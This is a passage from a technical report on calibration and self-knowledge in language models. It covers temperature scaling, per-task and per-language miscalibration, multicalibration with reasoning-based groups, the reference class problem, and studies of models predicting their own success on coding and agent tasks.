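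Overconfidence on knowledge questions also fits the findings of *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) on Jev, the model that made this design popular. Jev did best when the input contained the evidence it needed, and fell behind text-generating models in medicine, finance and law. In controlled tests, it often picked the most likely outcome but greatly overstated its probability.

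Imam trained almost every Zuse version only once, so it's unclear how much the error on each source would change if training were repeated. The agreement between the three sizes is also weaker evidence than three separate studies would be, because one developer built all three models to the same design.

Imam also used the European suite to choose between models and diagnose their errors, so the scores on it are probably too good. The results on other tests were worse. On When2Call, which tests whether a model should use a tool, answer directly, ask for more information or say that it can't help, the 27B model was right 57.5% of the time with a mean confidence of 72.9%. Its average ECE across 14 public English datasets was 0.100, although Imam tested a compressed version of the model and used ten bins instead of 15.

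Outsiders cannot check the training data, which Imam keeps secret for commercial reasons. Imam found none of the suite's 11 sources in the final list of training sources but did not compare the text of individual rows. Imam's company, Bineric AI, sells Zuse, which is a reason for caution about the headline accuracy. It is a weaker reason to doubt the reported errors by source, since they do little to help sell the product.

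### Why one temperature is not enough

The Zuse models had these errors even though Imam had already applied the standard correction, temperature scaling. A model first gives each possible answer k a score zₖ, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a higher one brings them closer together, and a lower one spreads them apart. When there are two possible answers, the formula raises the odds to the power 1/T. A confidence of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 67% (2 to 1) at T = 2 and 94% (16 to 1) at T = 0.5. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the best logarithmic score on a set of questions with known answers.

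Correcting a model with a single temperature works well when its errors mostly run in one direction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used this method to cut the ECE of an overconfident image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. On most of their datasets, it matched or beat methods with many more parameters. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports similar success with language models that moderate content. Every general-purpose model tested was overconfident, and one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

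But a single temperature cannot make a model less confident about quizzes and more confident about grammar. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature never increases the probability of the top answer on any input. In the earlier example of 200 answers with 80% confidence, if each question has two options, the quiz answers need a temperature of about 1.55, which would lower their confidence to 71%. The grammar judgements need about 0.73, which would raise theirs to 87%. The best single temperature, 1.05, gives every answer a confidence of 79%, which is eight points too high for the quiz and eight points too low for grammar.

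In Imam's tests, the single temperature reduced the 27B model's error on 7 of the 11 sources. Temperatures fitted to each source separately would have ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5. With two options, a temperature of 0.25 turns a confidence of 80% into 99.6%, while a temperature of 2.5 turns it into 64%.

A single temperature can create errors in categories that had none. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes this in a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters. Before temperature scaling, the model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general decisions and, on average, well calibrated on medical ones. Scaling reduced its overconfidence on general decisions to 1.4 points but made it underconfident by 1.1 points on medical decisions and 2.0 points on financial ones. The pooled ECE still improved at all three model sizes tested. These errors are much smaller than those of the Zuse models, but they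 arise in the same way.

*Chinese Decision* recommends using a separate temperature for each task when the user knows the task in advance. This requires enough questions with known answers for each task that the model gets some wrong. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a model gets every calibration question right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which would make it completely certain of every answer. All three Zuse models scored between 99.5% and 100% on a German retrieval task, so a small sample from it could easily contain no errors. One safeguard is to keep the temperature at 1 or above, but this would also rule out the correction that the grammar judgements need.

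A temperature fitted for a task may not carry over to other models. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests small language models that state their confidence in words or numbers. Across 14 pairs of model and task, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature, 0.155 with one for each task, and 0.072 with one for each pair. The Zuse models shared a pattern of errors, but these results suggest that developers should not expect unrelated models to share it.

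### Does language matter as well?

Imam concluded that the Zuse models' calibration depended on the task and not on the language. The evidence comes from reading and topic questions with parallel versions in 26 languages, with 400 rows per language. For the 27B model, the overconfidence gap had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across languages, while sampling noise alone would produce about 1.4.

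Splitting the whole suite by language gave ECEs of up to 0.067. Imam attributes this largely to the mix of tasks, since the grammar and quiz questions are in Nordic languages. An evaluator who looked only at the results by language might have blamed the languages for errors that came from the tasks.

Another group's study of Jev, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. On 172 medical exam questions in Spanish and English, Jev's mean confidence was within 1.5 points of its accuracy in both languages. On 52 written case descriptions, where it had to choose the diagnosis from a list, it was right half the time with a mean confidence of 66%. The 16-point gap is uncertain because the sample is small, but it is far larger than any difference between the two languages.

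However, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same month as Imam's, found that language matters. It tested 25 decision models on parallel questions in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower but confidence was only 1.8 points lower, so the models were more overconfident. This was true for 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language.

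The two results are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the studies looked at different tasks. Imam compared languages only on reading and topics. When Du and colleagues broke down their results, overconfidence grew by just 0.1 points on the same topic test and 1.7 on the same reading test. The largest increases were on tasks that Imam's language comparison left out:

| Task in the 25-model study | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Growth in overconfidence |
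|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Reading comprehension | −4.7 | −3.0 | +1.7 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | −8.3 | −4.1 | +4.2 |
| Toxicity | −6.1 | −1.3 | +4.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | −9.8 | −4.0 | +5.9 |

(Changes are in percentage points relative to English. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The studies also covered different sets of languages. Imam studied European languages, which the Zuse models were meant to serve. In the larger study, by Du and colleagues, overconfidence grew by 3.5 points in Swahili and 2.7 in Tamil and Thai, but by only 0.8 or 0.9 in German, French and Spanish. Imam could hardly have detected such small changes with one model at a time and 1.4 points of sampling noise. Imam also measured how much the languages differed from each other, so an equal shift in every language except English would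 barely have shown up. Du and colleagues compared each language with English and averaged over 25 models, which makes small shifts much easier to detect.

Task and language also interact. On safety questions in Swahili, overconfidence grew by 11.6 points, while on reasoning questions it changed by less than a point on average across languages. Splitting the results by task alone or by language alone would partly hide an error concentrated in one combination of the two.

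Du and colleagues also fitted a temperature for each language, using 500 questions with known answers. This lowered the average ECE outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English temperature left the models underconfident by 2.1 points on average. No single temperature helped two of the 25 models.

### Thresholds that fail on new questions

Many users of decision models set a confidence threshold. The software accepts answers above it and sends the rest to a person. A user who can tolerate errors in 5% of the accepted answers would naturally find the lowest threshold that stays within this limit on past questions and keep using it.

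Imam tried this with the two halves of a public English test suite, each with 764 rows. A threshold that gave 5% errors among accepted answers on the first half gave 8.9% on the second. A threshold chosen on the second half was too strict for the first. It gave only 2.4% errors but accepted 61% of the answers when it could have accepted 78% within the error limit, so the user would have paid people to check answers unnecessarily.

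The same thing happens when users move to a new language. Du and colleagues chose thresholds that made accepted answers 95% accurate in English. In Tamil, the accepted answers were only 90% accurate, so the error rate doubled. Stricter thresholds could restore 95% accuracy in Tamil, but the models would then answer only 60% of the questions by themselves, compared with 85% in English.

Changing the task can have much larger effects. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) examines thresholds for rejecting a question because none of the offered answers is right. For each of two models, thresholds chosen to wrongly reject at most 5% of answerable questions on one task exceeded that limit in 6 of 12 transfers to another task. One threshold for Jev, set on a task of classifying encyclopedia entries, rejected 69% of answerable questions about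 the emotion in a text. A threshold from the emotion task never rejected any questions.

Recalibrating for a new task helps only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, every model exceeded a 20% error limit on a test of common misconceptions when it used thresholds from a science exam. Recalibration reduced one model's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but another stayed about 30 points over the limit because its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

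The grammar judgements in Imam's suite also have this problem. The 27B model got 73% of them right, but even with a confidence threshold chosen on the same questions, it could answer only 8% of them within a 5% error limit. Correcting its underconfidence by temperature scaling would not raise that share, because with two options, changing the temperature does not change how the answers rank by confidence.

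## A predictor calibrated by topic that still fails within topics

Calibrating predictions for each task or topic, the obvious remedy for errors like those of the Zuse models, can still leave large errors within a topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show this in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, a study from October. They built a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, had answered a question correctly, and calibrated it on 39 topics.

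Among new questions about computer security, the predictor gave 87 answers a 70% to 80% chance of being correct. Its average prediction for them was 76.1%, and 74.7% were correct, so it looked well calibrated. But Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the success rate depended heavily on whether that reasoning had treated more than one answer as plausible:

| Computer-security answers given 70–80% | Number | Mean prediction | Correct |
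|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning weighed several answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| All other answers | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Both together | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

(The study gives the 53, and the other two counts follow from the percentages.)

The predictor was 26 points too high for the first group and 14 points too low for the second. The masked error is about 0.039, almost the same as in the invented software and security example. The smaller group has 34 answers, so its success rate has a standard error of about nine points, and chance can't explain a difference of 41 points. But Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so the typical gap in other topics is probably smaller.

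### Multicalibration

The 39 topics overlap. A question about medical regulations can belong to both medicine and law, so correcting the predictions for medicine also changes the calibration for law. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even if the groups overlap.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to protect against discrimination. They worried, for example, that a lender might give every member of a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. That prediction could be right for the community on average but too low for all its creditworthy members.

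No one can achieve perfect calibration in every group from limited data, so the definition includes a tolerance, α. In the version that Fedorova and colleagues use, a predictor is multicalibrated if, for every group g,

Σᵥ P(p = v | g) · (v − E[Y | p = v, g])² ≤ α / P(g)

The left side is Murphy's reliability term, calculated within the group. On the right, P(g) is the group's share of all cases, so smaller groups may have larger errors.

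The usual algorithm starts from an existing predictor and corrects it one piece at a time:

1. Divide each group by the current prediction. One piece might be "computer-security answers with a prediction of 0.7".
2. For each piece, find the gap between the prediction and the success rate. Square it and multiply by the piece's share of all cases.
3. Take the piece with the largest result and replace its prediction with its success rate.
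4. Repeat with the new predictions until every group is within the tolerance.

Each correction lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by exactly the amount calculated in step 2. Since the Brier score can't go below zero, the process has to end.

Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common cases, called A, B and C here. A always succeeds, and B and C always fail. The predictor starts at 0.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C. A and C form one group, and B is alone in the other. With α = 0.2, the limit is 0.2 ÷ ⅔ = 0.3 for the group with A and C, and 0.2 ÷ ⅓ = 0.6 for B.

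- A and C both have a prediction of 0.2, and half of them succeed. The squared gap is 0.3² = 0.09, well within the limit of 0.3.
- B's squared gap is 0.9² = 0.81, which is over its limit of 0.6. The algorithm changes B's prediction to 0, and the Brier score falls by 0.81/3 = 0.27.
- Both groups are now within their limits, so the algorithm stops.

A's prediction is still 0.2 when it should be 1. The algorithm didn't correct this because it checked A only together with C, where most of the error cancels. If we add a third group containing only A, its squared gap of 0.64 is over the limit of 0.6, so the algorithm corrects the prediction.

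| | A | B | C | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Original predictions | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.497 |
| After correction with two groups | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.227 |
| After adding the third group | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.013 |

The computer-security answers have the same problem as A and C. Grouping by topic alone cannot separate the answers that are too high from those that are too low.

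Real data adds sampling error, which limits how many corrections are worth making. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires little extra data. But in their general bound, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the data needed by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45.

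Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when they brought the method to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. On all six of their question sets, the basic algorithm had a worse Brier score on average than a single correction that ignored groups. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the basic algorithm scored 0.252 and the single correction scored 0.230.

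They then changed the algorithm to correct larger pieces, such as all predictions below 0.7 in a group, and to stop when the score on a separate set of questions stopped improving. This lowered the MMLU score to 0.225. In a test with MMLU's own topics, the new version had a lower calibration error than the single correction in 12 of 16 topics. The squared error fell from 0.070 to 0.019 for ethics but rose from 0.033 to 0.064 for religion.

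### Adding groups based on reasoning

To get a simple starting score, Fedorova and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B each question again with the answer it had given, asked whether the answer was correct, and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". They used software to group questions with similar meanings into topics.

For the reasoning groups, another model, Gemma4-31B, read each piece of reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step in a second way. It did not see the original question or the correct answer.

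They tested the predictors on MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, and two sets of factual questions with short answers, TriviaQA and PopQA.

| Brier score on new questions | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Overall success rate for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| One correction for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
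| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

The second row is a baseline calculated from Qwen3-8B's accuracy, which ranged from 83% on MMLU to 21% on PopQA. The original score was worse than this baseline on all four benchmarks. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, even the corrected score barely beat the baseline, so the model's judgement of its own answers contained little useful information. Most of the later improvement on these two benchmarks came from the groups, which improved the predictor's calibration and also helped it tell right answers from wrong ones.

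Adding the reasoning groups did not systematically worsen calibration by topic. Using only the reasoning groups improved it, although the algorithm never used the topics. On MMLU, the squared calibration error of the worst topic was 0.061 with one correction for all answers, 0.031 with topic groups and 0.029 with reasoning groups. Some of the apparent topic error therefore seems to come from how the model reasoned. But on PopQA, the worst topic's error was 0.192 with reasoning groups and 0.090 with topic groups.

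Fedorova and colleagues also tried groups that were much easier to compute, based on the length of the reasoning and how often it used phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". Adding these groups to the topics gave about 60% of the improvement on the first three benchmarks and about 20% on PopQA.

The reasoning groups also carried over better to new kinds of questions. The study fitted predictors on one benchmark and tested them on another, in all 12 possible directions. Using both kinds of groups beat using topics alone every time, and using reasoning groups alone beat using both in 11 of the 12. Transfer could still go badly. A predictor fitted on MMLU with topic groups scored 0.468 on PopQA, worse than the original score of 0.382. Reasoning groups lowered this to 0.245, but predicting PopQA's overall success rate for every answer would have scored better, at 0.166.

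All these results come from one small model answering short questions. The groups also describe attempts rather than tasks, because they depend on reasoning that doesn't exist until the model has tried the question. They can help someone decide whether to trust an answer, but not whether to give the model the question.

### When extra groups help

Extra groups can improve the Brier score only if they change what the algorithm does. Fedorova and colleagues prove that this requires at least one of two conditions. Either a correction to a new group is at some point worth more than any correction to an old one, or the predictor is still outside the tolerance for a new group after the corrections to the old groups are finished. Otherwise, the algorithm makes the same corrections in the same order and ends with the same predictions.

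Meeting this condition does not guarantee an improvement. In another example from the study, three equally common cases have true success rates of 1, 0 and 0.6, and the predictor assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The only group contains the first two cases. The algorithm corrects both, so the predictions become 1, 0 and 0.2, with a Brier score of 0.133.

If we add a group containing all three cases, the most valuable correction becomes the one to the first and third cases together, which share a prediction of 0.2 and have an average success rate of 0.8. After this correction, all three cases have a prediction of 0.8. Both groups are within the tolerance of α = 0.2, so the algorithm stops with a Brier score of 0.32. A stricter tolerance would only partly undo the damage, because the first two cases now have the same prediction and no group separates them. The algorithm could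 do no better than predictions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, with a score of 0.247.

The algorithm went wrong because it always takes the largest immediate improvement, even when doing so merges cases it should keep apart. An evaluator who adds groups to improve accuracy therefore has to check the result on new data, as Fedorova and colleagues did.

### Searching for groups nobody has named

The ten questions about reasoning came from people who had read some of it and guessed what might matter. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid such guesses. It uses only the inputs, predictions and results to look for regions where a model's predictions are consistently too high or too low.

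For each input x, the method estimates the local error by averaging the errors on similar inputs:

δ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here pᵢ is the prediction for past case i, yᵢ is its result, and the weight wᵢ increases with the case's similarity to x. A negative δ means overconfidence, and a positive δ means underconfidence.

Deciding which inputs count as similar is difficult. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a neural network to arrange the inputs so that the average of δ² is as large as possible. δ is large when overconfident and underconfident cases are far apart, and close to zero when they are mixed together, because their errors cancel. The network could also raise the average by placing every case on its own, but δ would then equal the random error of a single result, so the training penalizes inputs with too few neighbours.

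In a simulation with three hidden clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one well calibrated, the estimated errors correlated with the true ones at 0.95. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 language models on four datasets, for 48 combinations. They divided new test cases into overconfident and underconfident regions, leaving out cases with an estimated error of less than five points. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worse region, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE, was at least 0.06 higher than the overall figure. On average, this region contained 41% of the test cases.

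One dataset contains questions about which of two chatbot replies people preferred, divided into helpfulness and harmlessness. For Qwen3-8B, the search found errors in opposite directions that were much larger than those this division showed.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose regions because their errors are large, but they find the regions with one set of cases and measure the errors on another. This avoids breaking the rule against picking categories after seeing the results.

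They also used the estimated errors to correct the predictions. Temperature scaling and another standard method, isotonic regression, improved calibration overall but often worsened it where it was already good. The local correction improved calibration in both miscalibrated regions without this side effect. But the regions found this way have no names, and the method does not show why the model is miscalibrated there. An engineer choosing which jobs to delegate can act on "overconfident about tax law", but would need to run the software on each new task to learn whether it falls in one of these regions.

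The models in this study were base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because they tend to be better calibrated and to use a wider range of probabilities. The results may therefore differ for the models most people use.

### Subjects where confidence is less informative

Subject is the most common way to divide questions, and *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compares subjects across an unusually large number of models. It gave 33 language models up to 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six domains, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on each question.

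The study measures discrimination, not calibration, so it shows where confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but not where confidence is too high or too low.

Confidence was most informative in applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, with an average AUROC of 0.750. It was least informative in natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Factual recall, social subjects and the humanities were in between, at 0.688 to 0.703. The applied subjects' lead was statistically significant over every domain except factual recall. The models had their lowest average accuracy in the applied subjects (83%), so easier questions do not explain this lead.

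The results for individual models are much less reliable. When Cacioli randomly split the questions in half, a model's pattern across the six domains in one half typically correlated at only 0.16 with its pattern in the other. Accurate models make few mistakes, and half of the combinations of model and domain had 20 errors or fewer. The study supports a general warning about confidence in science and formal reasoning, but it doesn't support choosing subjects for a particular model.

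The domains also turned out to be fairly arbitrary. How informative a model's confidence was in one subject had an average correlation of 0.173 with how informative it was in another, whether or not the two subjects were in the same domain. If the domains were natural categories, the correlation should be higher within them.

In the first version, the software filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find one in a reply. This error affected 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and gave the model an AUROC of 0.530, close to chance. The first version wrongly presented this as a distinctive weakness of the model. Without the filled-in values, the AUROC is 0.800, although the remaining replies are not a random sample.

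### The reference class problem

The 34 computer-security answers for which the model had weighed several options were right 50% of the time. They belong to a larger group, computer-security answers with predictions between 70% and 80%, that was right 74.7% of the time. Each of the 34 may also belong to other groups with different success rates, such as answers with long reasoning or questions about encryption. Which of these rates is the probability that a particular answer is correct?

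Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn raised it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later named it. Hu (2024) applies it to calibration in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. She challenges the claim that if a risk score is calibrated within groups such as races, the same score means the same thing for people of every race.

Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among white people with this score, 80% have the predicted outcome, and the same is true of 20-year-olds. The score is therefore calibrated by race and by age. But among people with this score, the rate is 67.5% for women and 70% for 20-year-old white women. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right way to group her, and Hu argues that people who interpret scores this way never defend that assumption.

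Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every possible group, so requiring this does not help. Any other predictor would be miscalibrated on the group made up of all the cases it got wrong. Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, but it still leaves some groups out, and the right group for one person may not be right for another.

Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest group with reliable statistics, but groups quickly become too small. Ten yes-or-no questions about reasoning have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. With 39 topics and ten levels of prediction, that makes about 400,000 combinations, while Fedorova and colleagues had 4,126 MMLU questions for testing. Almost every question would be alone in its group. Multicalibration is feasible because it checks each topic and each reasoning question separately, which requires only 490 comparisons.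 However, it does not guarantee calibration within combinations it does not check.

In a group of one, the success rate is either 0 or 1. Detommaso and colleagues point out that this may be the true probability, because once a question and its answer are fixed, the answer is either right or wrong. A probability like 75% then describes what someone knows about the answer, and people who know different things can correctly give different probabilities.

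The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability. Hu reports that Hájek doubts anyone will find a general rule for choosing the right group, but an evaluator doesn't need one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask for calibration only in groups that are large enough and that someone could have identified from the data in advance. This excludes Hu's group of all the cases the predictor got wrong. A great many groups remain, and an evaluator can use the decision at hand to narrow them down.

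Fedorova and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of groups. Some groups, such as medical questions, where a wrong answer could hurt someone, matter for reasons outside the statistics. The predictor has to be calibrated for these even if this doesn't improve its overall accuracy. Other groups, such as those based on reasoning, are worth including only if they improve the predictions.

The decision also determines what information is available. A manager choosing which questions to give the model knows their topics but can't see any reasoning yet, so the manager should use success rates by topic. A reviewer who sees the finished answers can also use the reasoning to make better predictions. Suppose the reviewer accepts any answer with at least a 70% predicted chance of being correct. Using only the topic-calibrated predictions, the reviewer would accept all 87 computer-security answers,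 22 of which are wrong. Using the reasoning as well, the reviewer would accept 53 answers, 5 of them wrong, and check the other 34, which contain the remaining 17 errors.

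## Models predicting their own success, from quiz questions to agent tasks

The predictor that Fedorova and colleagues fitted on exam questions did badly on short factual ones. A model that predicts its own success might avoid this problem, since it could in principle have information about its abilities on any kind of task. Tests since 2022 only partly support this. Models can usually rank tasks, even unfamiliar ones, by likelihood of success with better than chance accuracy, but the probabilities they state are often far from their success rates.

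### Training on trivia, testing on arithmetic

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question. The models made this prediction, called P(IK) for "I know", after reading the question and before writing an answer.

To get training data, they had the model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target for that question was 2/3. They then added a small output layer to the model and trained it with the logarithmic score to predict these targets.

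The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on new trivia questions after training on trivia alone. Kadavath and colleagues also tested it on arithmetic, on supplying the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA), on writing Python functions, and on school maths problems (GSM8K). They then trained another version on everything except the maths problems.

| | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier | Trained on four kinds: AUROC | Trained on four kinds: Brier |
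|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

(For these scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.)

Ranking carried over to new tasks better than calibration did. The model trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times that of the model also trained on arithmetic. On missing words, it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 0.5 every time.

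On new kinds of task, the model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident. Training on four kinds of task improved calibration on the maths problems but turned the underconfidence into overconfidence. Someone who had learned to adjust the earlier model's predictions upwards would have made the later model's predictions worse by doing the same.

The predictions responded sensibly to the information available to the model. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, it gave 78%, although its training had not included such articles. The article is a capability setting because it makes the question easier to answer, so the prediction should rise.

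The evidence is weaker that the models were predicting their own success in particular, because a predictor can do well just by recognizing which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of the same size that had learned from different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A gave an average probability of 0.463 to the questions that only it got right and 0.408 to those that only model B did. Model B gave 0.477 to its own questions and 0.409 to A's. Each model favored its own questions, but only by about 0.06, so most of what the models had learned was probably how difficult questions are in general.

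These models are more than four years old and far weaker than those now in use, and they had not been further trained to act as assistants.

### Coding tasks, short and long

Later models can state a probability in plain text without special training. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would have serious consequences. The models attempted the tasks separately.

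Some of the models normally reason at length before they answer. Barkan and colleagues turned this off so that a model couldn't solve the task in its reasoning before predicting whether it would succeed. The predictions and success rates for these models therefore come from a weaker setting than the one most people use.

Every model was overconfident, unlike the models of 2022, which were mostly underconfident. Most of the overconfident models were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

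Barkan and colleagues also tested ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five Claude, on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (one task would not run). In each task, an agent has to fix a real problem in a software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

| Models | Overconfidence on short tasks | AUROC on short tasks | During SWE-bench tasks |
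|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No trend with capability | No trend; several models above most Claude models | Not tested |
| GPT and o1 | No trend with capability | No trend; several models above most Claude models | Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident; AUROC mostly rose |
| Claude | Smaller in more capable models | Mostly lower, but rising with capability | Sonnet models became more overconfident; AUROC rose, then fell below its starting level |

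(The short-task results do not include o1.)

The Claude models' progress on short tasks was not clearly matched on long ones. On SWE-bench, models that completed more tasks typically did not have a higher AUROC, and GPT-4o, the only model that became much less overconfident, was the weakest tested. Models that reasoned before answering predicted no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence grew faster on tasks they went on to complete than on tasks they went on to fail, which separated the two groups. AUROC then fell as confidence on the failed tasks caught up and the separation shrank.

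All the models in the study are older than the leading models now in use. The newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025.

### Why rational decisions earned so little

Barkan and colleagues also tested how models act on their predictions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one BigCodeBench task. A model that accepted a contract had to write the code, and it earned $1 if the code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out.

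Half of the contracts were for tasks that every model had solved before, and half for tasks that every model had failed. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a series of nine, and each model went through all of them. (GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the first runs, so they got a slightly different selection of tasks.)

Let a be the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts and b the share of unsolvable ones. The expected profit per contract offered is

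½a − ½b = ½(a − b)

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. A perfect predictor would earn 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 per series.

A model can rank contracts fairly well and still earn nothing. Take an invented model that states 0.9 for 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 0.7 for all the others:

| Stated probability | Share of contracts | Actual success rate | Profit expected from stated probability | Actual average profit |
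|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 70% | +$0.80 | +$0.40 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 30% | +$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| All contracts | 100% | 50% | +$0.60 | $0 |

Both kinds of contract look profitable at the stated probabilities, so accepting them all is rational. But the contracts rated 0.7 lose 40 cents each on average, which wipes out the profit on the others. If the model accepted only those rated 0.9, it would earn 20 cents per contract offered, or $1.80 per series. Its AUROC would be 0.70 under both policies.

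The real models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of its offers. Its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. Profits also rose sharply for the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average prediction fell to 50%, even though half the contracts were impossible for it.

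To check whether the decisions were rational, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold that separated accepted contracts from declined ones, given how much money the model had at the time. The models kept to such thresholds quite consistently. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u(w) is the value that the model's choices imply for having w dollars. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 when the model has no money, and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3 ≈ −2.3, which means that losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as winning one. The choices of every model implied that more money was better and that losses weighed more than equal gains.

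Barkan and colleagues call this risk aversion, but the experiment cannot separate a dislike of losses from two other explanations. The models may have been following the prompt, which included instructions to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A strict threshold is also a good correction for inflated probabilities. In the invented example, a model that aims only to maximize average profit should refuse contracts rated 0.7.

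The choice of tasks also limits what the profits show about self-knowledge. All the models succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so a model could have earned the full $4.50 just by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general. The contracts did not include the 676 tasks on which models differed, which would have tested whether a model knows its own abilities.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests self-knowledge using only models' choices, not their stated probabilities. It finds increasingly strong evidence that leading models released since early 2024 can assess their confidence in an answer and act on it. An interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...*, finds that this ability also differs between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and short-answer formats.

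### Better calibration without better ranking

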